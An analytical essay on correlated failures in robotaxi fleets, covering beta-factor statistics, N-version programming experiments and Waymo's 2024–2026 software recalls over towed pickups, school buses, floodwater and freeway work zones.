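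Earlier in 2026, Zipper argued in *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* that we do not know. The Argument replied in *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* that Waymo's cars put people in harm's way roughly 80 to 90 percent less often on a wide range of measures. The reply is more convincing about injuries on city streets, especially since the IIHS study came out.

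Waymo says it has driven too few miles to compare deaths separately. At the 2018 national rate of 1.13 deaths per 100 million miles, a fleet no safer than human drivers would have a 5 percent chance of covering 265 million miles without a death. Waymo has driven only slightly more than that, and the San Francisco pile-up was fatal.

The safety engineer Philip Koopman stresses that Waymo's results do not carry over to other companies. He also considers Waymo's claims overstated and expects the net effect at scale to remain unknown for years. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reports that companies' safety claims lack a common standard. The IIHS researchers could calculate crash rates only for Waymo, because other operators publish few or no mileage figures. They counted 41 driverless Cruise crashes serious enough to report to the police, but could not tell whether that number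 was high or low for the distance driven.

### What an average crash rate leaves out

A crash rate is the number of crashes divided by the number of miles driven, so it doesn't show whether the crashes happened one at a time or all together. For example, two fleets of 4,000 cars could both average one failure a day. In the first, each car has a 1 in 4,000 chance of failing on any given day, independently of the others. In the second, there is a 1 in 4,000 chance each day that all the cars fail together, which would happen about once every eleven years, and they never fail otherwise. After three years, the second fleet has about a 76 percent chance of having had no failures, and anyone comparing the two records would then prefer it.

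Waymo calculates the confidence intervals for its crash rates with a Poisson distribution, which treats crashes as independent events. That is reasonable for ordinary collisions, which happen at different times and places for different reasons. But the intervals do not estimate how likely one fault is to disable hundreds of cars in an hour if this has not happened during the miles on record. Those miles also leave out some of the conditions that might cause such a failure, such as snow, because the cities in Waymo's comparison get no appreciable amount of it.

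The crash rate leaves out some simultaneous failures because Waymo's comparison counts a crash only if something touched the Waymo car. When many cars stop together, as they did in San Francisco in December 2025, the rate changes only if there is a collision. It would not include an ambulance stuck behind one of the stopped cars.

Waymo also pools the miles from all its software versions, because smaller samples would give less certain results. The average therefore mostly describes older software. At four million miles a week, a new version installed across the fleet would be in about three injury crashes in its first week if it were as safe as the average. A version twice as dangerous would be in five or six, but a version of average safety could easily have that many by chance.

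## Correlated failure and how it differs from coupling

Cars can fail together because one car's failure causes another's, as in a pile-up, or because a shared cause acts on each of them separately. If a wrong entry in a shared map sends forty cars down the same closed road, no car has affected another. Engineers call this second kind a common-cause failure. Correlated failure is a broader term for all failures that occur together more often than independent failures would, whatever the reason.

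Shared software "couples" the cars of a fleet in the everyday sense of the word, but not in Perrow's sense, and the difference affects which precautions can work.

### Spread or shared cause

Two failures are independent if knowing about one tells you nothing about the other. The chance of both is then the product of their separate chances. For example, if each of two cars has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in a given hour, the chance that both fail in that hour is 1 in 100 million. A higher chance means that the failures are correlated, but it isn't enough to identify the cause.

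In *Common Cause Failures*, a lecture on risk assessment, Rausand distinguishes cascading failures from common-cause failures. In a cascading failure, the first item to fail shifts its load to its neighbours, which then fail and pass the load on. In a common-cause failure, the shared cause acts on every item directly. He cites a 1980 proposal by Smith and Watson to count only "first-in-line" failures as common-cause, which excludes later failures in a cascade.

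Coupling and correlated failure differ in whether the other cars would still have failed without the first one. In a pile-up, which is a case of coupling, they might have driven on. The failure is correlated when forty cars share a map that wrongly shows a closed road as open, because the other thirty-nine would still take that road if the first car were removed.

Longer gaps between cars protect against a pile-up but not against a wrong map, which can cause errors in cars at opposite ends of a city. To reduce that risk, the operator could check the map more carefully, send it to a few cars first, or use a second supplier's map in part of the fleet, though these measures would not reduce the number of cars in a pile-up in fog.

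Correlated failure and coupling can both happen in one evening. The forty cars fail from a common cause. If they block the junction behind them, robotaxis with a correct map cannot get through either, and these later failures come from coupling.

Engineers use "coupling" in a different sense from Perrow, and the two are easy to confuse. Rausand splits a shared cause into a root cause, which explains why an item failed, and a "coupling factor", which explains why several did. Coupling factors are similarities between the items, such as the same design, software, procedures, maintenance staff or location. Two robotaxis from the same fleet in the same city share nearly all of these, but they may be no more tightly coupled in Perrow's sense than two cars with different owners.

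### Where Perrow put shared causes

Perrow classed shared causes under complexity. *Accidents, Normal* lists "common-mode connections" among the signs of a complex system, along with proximity and feedback loops, and gives "dedicated connections" as the corresponding sign of a linear system. Its signs of tight coupling include no shared causes.

*Normal Accidents* (Charles Perrow, 1999) cites E. W. Hagen, an editor of the journal *Nuclear Safety*, who concluded that common-mode failures result from adding complexity to designs. Yet engineers often add that complexity to prevent such failures, for example by installing spare components.

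*Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems* (Sammarco, 2005) measures common-mode connections by representing a computer system as a graph of dependencies and counting how many other nodes each node feeds. In a similar graph of a fleet, a dispatch server for 4,500 cars would score 4,500. The paper treats coupling as a separate property from common-mode connections.

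A software defect would be harder to find in such a graph, because each car runs its own copy of the code and no line joins one copy to another. The copies all come from the company that wrote the code.

By Perrow's criteria, shared software and services make a fleet more complex but do not by themselves make it tightly coupled. The cars can be loosely coupled to one another and still all fail together. However, a shared service can be tightly coupled to each car even if no car affects any other, for example if a car can only continue for a few seconds without an answer from a server.

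### Four patterns of correlated failure

Correlated failures in a fleet differ depending on what the cars share and what triggers the failures. The four examples here are invented.

Cars may share a defect but meet its triggers at different times and places. Suppose the software in every car mistakes the lowered ramp of a car transporter for open road, and a car meets such a ramp once every ten million miles. A fleet that drives four million miles a week will have a failure about every two and a half weeks, perhaps in Phoenix and then in Los Angeles. Each failure looks like an isolated accident, and the operator has time to deal with it before the next. But the first failure is evidence that every other car would make the same mistake. Uber's test cars in Tempe were in this position.

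Engineers disagree about whether failures with a shared cause count as common-cause failures when they happen far apart in time. Rausand gives the example of gas detectors in a damp room, which may fail a long time apart even though the humidity affects them all. He also quotes the nuclear industry's definition, which requires the failures to exist simultaneously or within a short interval.

A shared defect is more disruptive when one event triggers it in many cars at once. Suppose the software rejects any sensor reading with an earlier time stamp than the one before it. When the clocks go back an hour in November, every robotaxi in California stops in the street. The cars in Phoenix keep driving because Arizona does not change its clocks.

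In software engineering, a program's failure region is the set of inputs on which it fails. Cars looking for passengers enter the transporter's failure region one at a time, whereas the clock change puts all the Californian cars into a failure region at once. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, note that a system can stay in a failure region for some time, and that a sudden change in driving conditions can cause an autonomous vehicle to make a series of mistakes. Their analysis concerns one system over time, but fog over a city could affect many cars in the same way.

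Cars without a defect can still fail together if they lose a service they all use. Suppose a fire in a data centre disables the server that assigns trips. Each car finishes its ride and parks, since it has no next job. This is inconvenient but not especially dangerous. If the fire also cuts off remote assistance, cars waiting for advice at a road closure will stay there. The harm depends on what a car can do without the service, and for how long.

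Finally, the operator may change something in every car. Suppose someone marks a tram-only street as open to cars, and the new map reaches the whole fleet on Monday night. On Tuesday morning, cars that have driven correctly for months turn onto the tracks. The mistake could equally be in the software, a setting or an instruction to remote staff. The operator knows when it made the change, which is a good clue to the cause, and it may be able to restore the old version. It could also have tried the change on a few cars first.

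Retraining a neural network can introduce new errors even when it improves overall accuracy. In *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020) retrained a network that sorted computer-network traffic into harmless sessions and attacks. Its accuracy on 170,603 test sessions rose from 97.7 to 99 percent, but it misclassified 784 sessions that it had previously classified correctly. A fleet operator who checked only average accuracy after a similar retraining would miss the new errors, and every car would then have them.

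### The beta-factor model

Engineers often describe common-cause failures with the beta-factor model, which divides each item's failure rate, λ, into an independent part and a part from shared causes, so that λ = λ(independent) + λ(common). The beta factor, β = λ(common) / λ, is the fraction of the failure rate that comes from shared causes. In this model, a shared cause makes every item fail at the same time.

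In a hypothetical fleet of 4,500 cars that runs day and night, each car has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in any hour, so an average of 0.45 cars fail per hour. If the failures are independent (β = 0), five or more cars will fail in the same hour about once a year, and ten or more about once in 1.8 million years.

Now suppose β is 1 percent. Each car's chance of failing from a shared cause is then 1 percent of 1 in 10,000, or one in a million per hour. Since that cause hits all the cars together, the whole fleet fails about once in a million hours, or 114 years. Over a million hours, we expect about 445,500 separate failures and one hour in which all 4,500 cars fail. That makes 450,000 failures in total, the same as without a common cause, so the mean is still 0.45 per hour.

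The variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is very different. For N cars that each have an hourly failure chance of p, it is approximately N(1 − β)p + N²βp. Here the independent part is about 0.45 and the common part is 20.25, so common failures raise the variance from about 0.45 to about 21.

| β | Mean failures per hour | Variance | Whole fleet fails about once in |
|---|---|---|---|
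| 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 | – |
| 0.1% | 0.45 | 2.5 | 1,141 years |
| 1% | 0.45 | 21 | 114 years |
| 5% | 0.45 | 102 | 23 years |
| 10% | 0.45 | 203 | 11 years |
| 100% | 0.45 | 2,025 | 1.1 years |

The mean is therefore a poor guide to how much help the operator needs. A crew that can recover five cars an hour would seem more than enough for a fleet that averages 0.45 failures an hour. But if all 4,500 cars needed a visit, the crew would take 900 hours, or more than five weeks. The problem is worse in a larger fleet. With 20,000 cars and the same β, the whole fleet would still fail only once in 114 years, but the variance would be about 400.

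The beta-factor model assumes that a shared cause disables every car, but real causes may affect only some of them. If the fleet were spread evenly over ten cities and each shared cause affected only one city, 450 cars would fail together about every 11 years, with β still at 1 percent. The variance would be about 2.5. The average number of failures would not change, but the worst hour would be much easier to handle.

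Rausand also criticizes the model for usually keeping the total failure rate constant, so that a lower β automatically means more independent failures. In practice, removing a shared cause should reduce the total number of failures.

### Why β is unknown for driverless fleets

Nobody knows β for a driverless fleet. In other industries, engineers estimate it from data, expert judgement or checklists. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, has a checklist of about 40 questions on matters such as physical separation, diversity and training. The checklist gives β values of 0.5 to 5 percent for the units that process signals and 1 to 10 percent for sensors and the devices that carry out the response. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) adapted the approach to software in digital control systems.

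None of these values applies to a fleet. The cars are deliberately alike, which suggests a higher β than for equipment that designers have tried to keep separate, but they are also spread over many streets and meet different triggers, which suggests a lower one.

Waiting for enough data is not practical either. At the failure rate in the example, the fleet would have to run for about 340 years without a fleet-wide failure to show with 95 percent confidence that β was below 1 percent. Adding cars would not shorten the wait, because a shared cause affects them all in the same hour. In a related result, Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify the assumption that separately written programs fail independently when the required reliability is extremely high.

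It is much easier to show that failures are not independent. In the example, a single hour with ten failures would be very strong evidence of a common cause or of failures spreading between cars. After the mass stoppages in San Francisco and Wuhan, an operator could hardly assume independence.

### Why different software helps less than expected

One possible remedy for the problems of identical software is N-version programming, in which several teams write programs from the same specification, and a computer runs them all and uses the majority answer. The idea comes from hardware, where spare parts work well because they wear out at different times. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* notes that this success does not automatically carry over to software, which fails because of design faults.

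If three programs each fail independently on 1 input in 1,000, the majority will be wrong on only about three inputs in a million. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether programs written separately do fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from simulated radar readings whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it ran on a million more.

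Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were correct more than 99.9 percent of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, including two tests on which eight failed. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) calculates that independent failures would have produced about 127 tests with two or more failures.

The students had made some of the same mistakes without discussing the work. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one forgot that three points can lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, not only when it is zero. About half the faults involved two or more programs.

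Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already developed a theory of such coincidences. Their main idea is that some inputs are harder than others for every program. Suppose that 99 percent of inputs cause no trouble, but that one program in ten fails on each of the rest. The average program then fails on 1 input in 1,000. Two programs picked at random can fail together only on the hard inputs, where the chance that both fail is 1/10 × 1/10. They therefore fail together on 1 input in 10,000, a hundred times as often as the 1 in a million expected if their failures were independent.

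In general, let θ be the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on a particular input. Eckhardt and Lee called this function the intensity of coincident errors. The chance that two programs fail together is the average of θ², which equals the square of the average θ plus the variance of θ. The failures are independent only if every input is equally hard. In the example, a vote among three programs would still cut failures from 10 to about 3 in 10,000 inputs. But if most programs failed on the hard inputs, the majority would usually be wrong there, and voting would make the system worse.

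Littlewood and Miller extended the theory in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* to programs developed by different methods. They showed that such diversity reduces the chance of simultaneous failure. It helps most when the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other. Darkness, for example, impairs a camera but not a lidar, while heavy fog can impair both.

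Knight and Leveson's evidence came from one small program, and most of the students had little work experience. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the study. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the researchers accused these critics of making inaccurate statements. A recent repetition by Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, supports the original result. They used the same specification but had AI systems write the programs, using 23 models and three programming languages. In a million tests of the 48 programs that passed the first screening, two or more failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected.

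Writing the programs in different languages did little to stop them from failing on the same inputs. Shape of Code counts 426 joint failures among the Pascal programs, 424 among the Python programs and 424 among the Rust programs. At least 416 of the 429 inputs must therefore have made two or more programs fail in each language. This fits Eckhardt and Lee's theory well. Ron and colleagues trace many of the failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, although Knight and Leveson did not attribute the common faults they found to the specification.

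Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, and 68 percent of the possible groups had no failures. Bloomfield and colleagues conclude from earlier experiments that diversity typically reduces failures by a factor of ten to a hundred, which is usually much less than would be expected if the programs failed independently.

A car also needs a rule for what to do when its sensors or programs disagree. Bloomfield and colleagues worked with an automated golf cart that measured distance using a stereo camera and a lidar. Two measurements can't form a majority, so the cart gave priority to the lidar and used the camera as a check. Knight and Leveson describe a railway system around Gothenburg that turned its signals red when two programs disagreed. A robotaxi could likewise stop when there is a disagreement, but if snow caused it,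 many cars might stop at once, and a precaution against crashes would have produced a different kind of correlated failure.

An operator could also run one program in half of its cars and a different one in the other half. A defect in only one program would then affect 2,250 cars instead of 4,500, though no single car would be safer. But the operator would have to develop and test two programs, and each would collect only half as many miles of evidence.

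### Human drivers also share triggers

Human crashes are correlated too. Ice on a bridge can make a dozen drivers crash in one morning, and a public holiday can put many drunk drivers on the road on the same night. A comparison between a fleet and human drivers would be unfair if it assumed that the humans fail independently.

Human drivers resemble a large collection of separately written programs. They learned from different people and have different habits, reflexes and tyres. On an icy morning, some stay at home and others drive slowly. Suppose that 4,500 people set out, each with an independent 1 in 500 chance of crashing. About nine will crash, and the number will rarely be below three or above fifteen.

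If 4,500 identical robotaxis set out instead, with a 1 in 500 chance that their software cannot handle this kind of ice, the average is again nine crashes. In the extreme case, however, either all of them crash or none do. Real fleets would fall in between, because cars with the same software still reach the ice at different speeds and from different directions.

Driverless cars avoid some of the shared triggers that cause human drivers to crash, such as alcohol. An operator can also keep its whole fleet in the depot when forecasters predict ice, whereas private drivers each decide for themselves whether to drive.

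## Shared software defects: what the recalls show

Waymo's recalls are the best public evidence of how shared defects affect a commercial fleet, because the company has to report how many cars had each defect and what happened.

### What a software recall is

To recall a product, a manufacturer files a report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. The manufacturer writes this "Part 573" report, named after the regulation that requires it, and states how many products the recall covers, what share of them have the defect, what could go wrong, how it learned of the problem and how it will fix it. NHTSA then publishes the report.

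NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), for example, describes Waymo's recall of 444 driving systems after two of its cars hit a pickup that a truck was towing. The recall covered every driverless car with software older than the release of 20 December 2023, and Waymo estimated that 100 percent had the defect. The share can be much lower in a recall over a bad batch of brake hoses, because only some cars received a bad hose, whereas every copy of a program has the same defect. Any of the 444 cars could therefore have made the same mistake, though only two did.

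*Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes a Waymo spokesperson who calls the latest recalls "voluntary". Waymo did decide on them itself, but legal duties follow from that decision. After the pickup recall, NHTSA sent Waymo a letter reminding it that equipment with a known defect cannot be sold until the manufacturer has remedied it. Waymo also had to file eight quarterly progress reports. After the May 2026 recall over flooded roads, for which Waymo had only an interim remedy, NHTSA required an amended report describing the final remedy.

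Much of this law suits companies that sell cars. Waymo owns its whole fleet, so it has no owners or dealers to notify, and it knows which software each car is running. Hogan points out in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that the cars can also stay in service during a recall because the fix is a software update.

When Waymo filed each of its first four recalls, every car already had the new software. It filed the May 2025 recall 137 days after the last car was updated, too late to warn anyone of the risk. In 2026, Waymo filed three of its four recalls before it had finished the remedy, and relied on driving restrictions in the meantime.

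### Eight recalls from 2024 to 2026

A single collision with a utility pole led to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), and a single car in floodwater led to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Other recalls followed repeated incidents. Waymo listed 16 collisions with gates and chains in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), 12 traffic citations involving school buses in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), and 13 entries into freeway work zones in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

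On 19 November 2026, Waymo filed two more recalls, one over closed freeway lanes and one over police hand signals. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) gives the figures for both.

| Filed | Recall | Cars | What the cars did | Known incidents | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2024 | 24E-013 | 444 | Misjudged the path of a pickup under tow | 2 collisions | New software, complete before filing |
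| June 2024 | 24E-049 | 672 | Hit a utility pole while pulling over | 1 collision | New software and map, complete before filing |
| May 2025 | 25E-034 | 1,212 | Hit gates, chains and similar barriers | 16 collisions | New software, complete before filing |
| Dec 2025 | 25E084 | 3,067 | Stopped for school buses but moved off too soon | 12 citations and one other event | New software, complete before filing |
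| May 2026 | 26E026 | 3,791 | Slowed but did not stop for floodwater on faster roads | 1 car in floodwater | Limits on where and when cars drive; final remedy pending at filing |
| June 2026 | 26E035 | 3,871 | Entered freeway work zones at speed | At least 13 entries | New software, complete on 29 June |
| Nov 2026 | 26E086 | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes | 11 entries | No freeway driving; final remedy pending at filing |
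| Nov 2026 | – | 4,488 | Did not stay stopped for police hand signals | – | New software, complete before filing |

In all six recall filings up to June 2026, Waymo reported that 100 percent of the recalled cars had the defect. The number of cars in a recall, and so the number sharing a single defect, grew tenfold in under three years.

None of those six filings reports an injury, and Waymo says the closed-lane incidents of autumn 2026 caused no injuries or collisions. This is partly luck, because people work on foot in freeway construction zones. Wilkins describes a Waymo driving a couple through one at a dangerous speed in May while police chased the car.

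### Functions that worked against each other

Some of these defects were complex interactions in Perrow's sense, much like those in the software of the Uber car in Tempe. For the utility pole, Waymo listed four conditions that all had to hold:

- The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard road edge between it and the surface where cars drive.
- The car's perception software gave the pole a low "damage score".
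- The pole was in the path that the car intended to take.
- There was no other object near the pole that the car would have avoided.

The map and the perception software normally back each other up. If the map had shown a hard edge, the car should have kept away from the pole despite the low score. Waymo changed both the map and the software. The collision in the Phoenix alley fits Perrow's definition of a system accident better than the fatal crash in Tempe does, although it damaged only the car.

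The school-bus defect also arose from an interaction, in this case between an existing feature and a software update. Waymo had designed its cars not to hold up "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. The feature caused no known trouble of this kind until the release of 20 August 2025, which changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. After that release, the software could classify a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus as blocking that bus or another priority vehicle. The car would then drive on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out.

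The old feature was sensible and the new prediction method may well have been better on average, so an engineer who tested each separately could have missed the problem. Waymo put the release on most of its cars in mid-September, and the first known event came on 22 September. Its engineers found the cause in October, after an increase in how often its cars passed stopped school buses led them to investigate.

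Seven Waymo cars drove between cones into a closed freeway lane, partly because the software was, in Waymo's words, "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards". Avoiding a hazard is normally right, but here it could send a car towards a worse one.

### Scattered incidents and clusters

Few of the recalled cars ever encountered the conditions that triggered the defect. The 16 collisions with gates and chains involved at most 1.3 percent of the 1,212 recalled cars and happened over two years, about one every seven weeks.

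Other incidents came in clusters, the smallest being the pair of collisions behind the first recall. On 11 December 2023 in Phoenix, a tow truck was driving straight ahead in a turning lane, pulling a pickup backwards at an angle, so that the pickup stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo wrongly predicted how the pickup would move and touched it. The tow truck did not stop, and several minutes later a second Waymo did the same thing.

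This was a common-cause failure, since the pickup would have been in the second car's way whether or not the first car had hit it. The first collision did give Waymo a warning, but staff had only a few minutes to act on it. In that time they would have had to notice a light contact, work out that the software was at fault and keep other cars away from a moving truck.

The work-zone entries were much more clustered. Of the 13 that Waymo listed in June 2026, five happened on 19 April in Phoenix and seven on 18 May in the San Francisco Bay Area. If the 13 had been spread randomly over the 38 days from the first to the last, the chance of seven falling on one day would have been less than one in a million. The cars must have shared a trigger, such as the same closure or several closures with similar cone layouts. Waymo did not give the exact locations.

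The size of such a cluster depends on how many of the fleet's cars pass while the trigger lasts and how likely each is to fail. Suppose a lane closure lasts eight hours and one of the fleet's cars passes every ten minutes. Then 48 cars pass, and if one in seven misreads the cones, about seven will drive into the closed lane. With five times as many of the fleet's cars on the road, about 34 would.

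### Three cars on 9 November 2026

Three more cars entered closed freeway lanes on 9 November 2026, according to the recall documents that Rivers cites. Three on one day is weaker evidence of a shared trigger than seven. If the 11 entries between 1 October and 9 November had fallen on random days, the chance of a day with three or more would still have been about 9 percent. The three entries would be stronger evidence of a shared trigger if they happened at one site.

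Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, cites California's regulator as reporting that three Waymos entered the same active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Potter dates this to 5 November and says that the next day a Waymo tried to pass police who were slowing traffic on Interstate 280.

Those dates look four days too early. On 17 November, Barmann (2026) wrote in *Waymos Get Kicked Off California Freeways Again After Viral Incident on I-280* that the police incident had happened the previous week, which began on 9 November. Rivers also places the incident one day after three cars drove into an active construction zone. The two accounts are consistent if the three cars at Burlingame are the three in the recall.

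The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, a second-hand summary, describes the three cars as entering construction zones "on separate occasions". That could mean separate sites or one site at different times, just as the two cars in Phoenix reached the pickup at different times. A single site is more likely, but this can't be confirmed until the exact times and locations are public.

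### Why the work-zone problem came back

Waymo tried to solve the work-zone problem three times in 2026. After the April incidents it restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes, including better awareness of closures. Seven cars then entered closed lanes on 18 May. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, and between 16 and 29 June it gave every driverless car new software that recognised work zones better and slowed the car when it might be in one.

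The cars began to return to freeways on 25 June. Waymo's November filing lists eight more incidents from 1 October to 6 November. Wilkins reports that Waymo updated the software again on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. The three entries dated 9 November came after that update.

The June remedy reached all 3,871 cars in two weeks, which is far better than most recalls of privately owned cars achieve. Replacing every faulty brake hose would largely fix a hose defect, but installing new software on every car does not guarantee that the software works in the situations that matter. In the autumn incidents, the new version failed in some of those situations.

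One reason may be that "enters freeway work zones" describes a result rather than a single mistake in the code. The cars drove past signs that closed a ramp in April, and drove between cones from the next lane in May. Road crews can combine signs, cones, barriers and parked trucks in many ways, and a fix for some arrangements may leave others in the failure region. The pickup defect was much narrower. It concerned a vehicle under tow at a persistent angle, and Waymo has filed no further recall over it. Even for gates and chains, Waymo claimed only that the new software "significantly reduced the likelihood" of collisions.

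Hardware design does not seem to have been the main cause. The June recall covered only Waymo's fifth-generation driving system, but the November recall also covers the sixth, and Wilkins reports that the October and November incidents involved both generations. Eckhardt and Lee's theory of coincident errors would predict this if some road layouts are difficult for any driving system. But the two generations are a poor test of that theory because they come from one company and may well share software, maps and training data.

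A later update could also have brought the problem back, since the school-bus recall shows that an update can make a car worse at something it used to do correctly. Neither Rivers nor Wilkins gives a cause for the autumn incidents, so this is only a possibility.

It is also possible that the June software helped a good deal. Waymo listed 13 entries in the 38 days up to 18 May, and 11 in the 138 days from 25 June to 9 November, when it had more cars. That is a drop of almost 80 percent in entries per day. But all 11 fell in the last 40 of those days, at nearly the spring rate. Without the number of freeway miles in each period, nobody outside the company can tell whether the software got better or the cars met fewer closures in the summer.

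After California barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, the company stopped freeway service in all its markets. This latest remedy does not depend on the software recognising anything. In April, Waymo similarly used weather controls and map changes to keep cars off faster roads that might flood. These restrictions keep cars away from the trigger but leave the defect in every car. They work immediately, but only while the operator can predict where the trigger will be, so they may work less well for flash floods than for freeways.

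### Tesla's recall of a driver-assistance system

In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States over Autosteer, a feature that helps keep a car in its lane while the driver supervises. It was the largest recall in this field, roughly 450 times the size of Waymo's in November 2026, though the cars were not driverless. NHTSA was concerned that Tesla's controls did not do enough to prevent misuse by inattentive drivers. Tesla sent out an over-the-air update with more alerts and stricter conditions for using the feature.

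Every recalled Tesla had the same weak safeguards, but a crash also required the driver to stop paying attention when Autosteer could not handle the road ahead. Two million drivers get distracted at different times, and most of them are watching when the feature makes a mistake. Their crashes should therefore be less correlated than those of a driverless fleet with a comparable defect. The closest parallel among robotaxi cases is the Tempe crash, where Uber also relied on a person to catch the software's errors.

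Waymo also owns its fleet and could decide to take all of it off the freeways, while Tesla's customers own their cars and choose when and where to use Autosteer. A count of two million cars is therefore a poor guide to how many might fail on the same day.

### What recalls leave out

A recall lists only the incidents that somebody noticed and the company chose to include. For school buses, Waymo listed 12 citations, but a car gets a citation only if an officer or a camera records the offence. The first known event, on 22 September 2025, led to no citation, and Waymo found it through its own monitoring. Its engineers saw the rate at which cars passed stopped buses go up, so they had evidently counted these events, but the filing does not include the count. The June filing lists 13 work-zone events, but that is a minimum, because Waymo wrote that it had considered "these and other events".

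Near misses are even harder to find. The flood recall describes one empty car on a road with a 40 mph limit. The defect was that a car might slow down for deep water but not stop. Other cars may have done the same at shallower puddles and driven through safely, leaving nothing to report. Likewise, a car that enters a closed lane after the crew has gone home does no harm, but it makes the same mistake as one that enters while the crew is working.

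Whether an incident becomes a recall also depends on judgement and negotiation. Waymo considered the collisions with the pickup minor and the situation exceptionally rare. It discussed them with NHTSA on five dates between December 2023 and February 2024 before deciding on a recall. NHTSA opened an investigation into the collisions with gates and chains in May 2024, and Waymo decided on a recall a year later. Before the school-bus recall, Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers pass stopped buses illegally. A company with a higher threshold for recalls could issue fewer of them for the same defects.

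Recalls also don't show defects that no car has triggered yet, and Waymo's dates suggest that a fleet can have several of these at once. Waymo gave the same start of production, 17 March 2022, for the pickup, pole, gate, flood and work-zone recalls. If that date is taken literally, its cars had all five defects long before the first recall in February 2024. The date may only mark the introduction of the fifth-generation system, and the software changed many times afterwards. Still, Waymo treated four years of software as affected by the flood defect, and the only event in that filing took place in the last month of that period.

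Some defects stay hidden until the operator expands its service. A fault in handling freeway closures cannot cause an incident while the driverless cars stay on city streets. A larger fleet also encounters rare triggers more often. A trigger that Waymo's fleet of February 2026 would have encountered every 25 weeks would appear about every four weeks in a fleet of 20,000 cars. Waymo filed two recalls in 2024, two in 2025 and four in 2026. More miles and new types of road could have caused that rise even if the software was no worse.

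## Software updates that reach every car

One software update introduced the school-bus defect to Waymo's cars, and a later one removed it. Updates let an operator repair a whole fleet in days, but they can spread a new fault just as fast. The harm from a faulty update depends largely on how many cars have it before somebody notices the fault.

### From a code change to the whole fleet

An update begins as a change to the code, a neural network or a setting. Engineers combine many of these changes into a candidate release and test it. *Showcasing Automated Vehicle Prototypes* (2024) quotes Waymo as saying that every software change goes through a release process that includes simulation, closed-course tests and driving on public roads.

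Simulation can expose a mistake without putting anyone at risk. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes how Waymo assembles specific traffic situations for an area, runs the candidate software through each one, and adds up the simulated collisions and serious injuries. The result has to meet criteria Waymo set beforehand. Waymo also checks the simulator by repeating some situations on a test track with the same software before starting driverless service. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Webb, Smith and colleagues, 2020) describes a second kind of simulation, which replays large amounts of recorded driving. If a test driver took over during the original drive, engineers can simulate what the software would have done if left in control.

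Passing simulation tests is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation*, warn that a driving system can become fitted to a fixed set of tests, so that it passes them without handling other situations as well. It can also pass by luck, for example if its planning software happens to choose a path that misses a pedestrian it never detected. People also design tests around what they themselves notice. If a network has wrongly learned that shirt colour predicts who will step into the road, tests that never vary shirt colour will not reveal the error.

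After these tests, an operator can install the release on a few cars, monitor them, and then install it on the rest. Webb and colleagues describe a field safety programme that collects reports of possible problems from riders, employees, suppliers and the public after a release. If a serious problem turns up, the operator can stop the release, switch off a feature, restrict where the cars drive, return to the previous version or write a new one. Returning to the previous version also brings back every defect that the new version had fixed.

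### The school-bus update of 2025

Waymo's school-bus recall is the clearest documented case of an update that introduced a new fault into a driverless fleet. Most cars received the August 2025 update about four weeks after its release date, and the recall report NHTSA published lists no events from the weeks when fewer cars were running it. The first known event came about a week after most cars received the update.

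On 30 October, Waymo's Field Safety Committee decided to release a correction ahead of the normal schedule, and the cars received it in stages between 5 and 17 November. That was eight weeks after the first known event. The last of the 12 citations dates from 14 November, when some cars may not yet have received the correction. Waymo does not report going back to the earlier version.

The correction did not stop the violations in Austin, Texas. CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas* reports that the city's school district counted five more in November and another on 1 December. Some of the cars in November may still have had the old software, but the car on 1 December must have had the new version. Either the correction was incomplete or that car passed the bus for a different reason.

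There may be a second case, though the evidence is thin. *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车，因车辆可能无法遵守交警手势停车* (2026), an article by the Chinese news site 界面, reports that the recall over police hand signals covers software older than the update of 17 September 2026, so that update repaired the fault. The autumn entries into closed freeway lanes began at least two weeks after it. The update may have worsened one behaviour while improving another, but a busy month for road works would also explain the timing.

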